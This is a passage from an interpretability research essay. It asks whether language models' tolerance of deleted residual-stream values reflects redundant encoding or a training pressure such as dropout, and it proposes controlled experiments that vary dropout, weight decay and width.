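Plateaus and basins are good evidence that later layers tolerate some error in their inputs, but a model can have them without storing multiple copies of a value. Setting a random 1 per cent of the residual stream's entries to zero turns the vector by about 6 degrees. With a wide enough plateau, the model's output would barely change, even if each value were stored only once. The encoding would be redundant in the sense that its values survive partial deletion, but training could have produced this tolerance purely because it suppresses interference.

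The deletion studies also don't show which training pressure causes models to compensate for deletions. They examined models after training, and those models differ in size, data, design and optimiser as well as in dropout. Compensation in a model without dropout shows only that dropout isn't necessary for it.

A direct test would be to train several language models on the same text, with the same architecture and starting weights, changing one pressure at a time. One group might differ only in its dropout rate, another in its weight decay and a third in its width. Researchers would repeat each setting from several random starts and compare the models at equal loss, since a model that predicts better may also be more robust for unrelated reasons.

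The explanations predict different results for such a test. If dropout rewards copies, a newly fitted probe should recover more from the remaining neurons in models trained with higher dropout rates. If crowding drives error correction, narrower models should have a higher exponent *p* along their features. If later layers simply reduce whatever error is left, self-repair should be about equally strong at every dropout rate, once researchers have separated out the effects of normalisation and reduced erasure. The Pythia models that Liu, Bauer and Manning trained at several dropout rates would be a good starting point.
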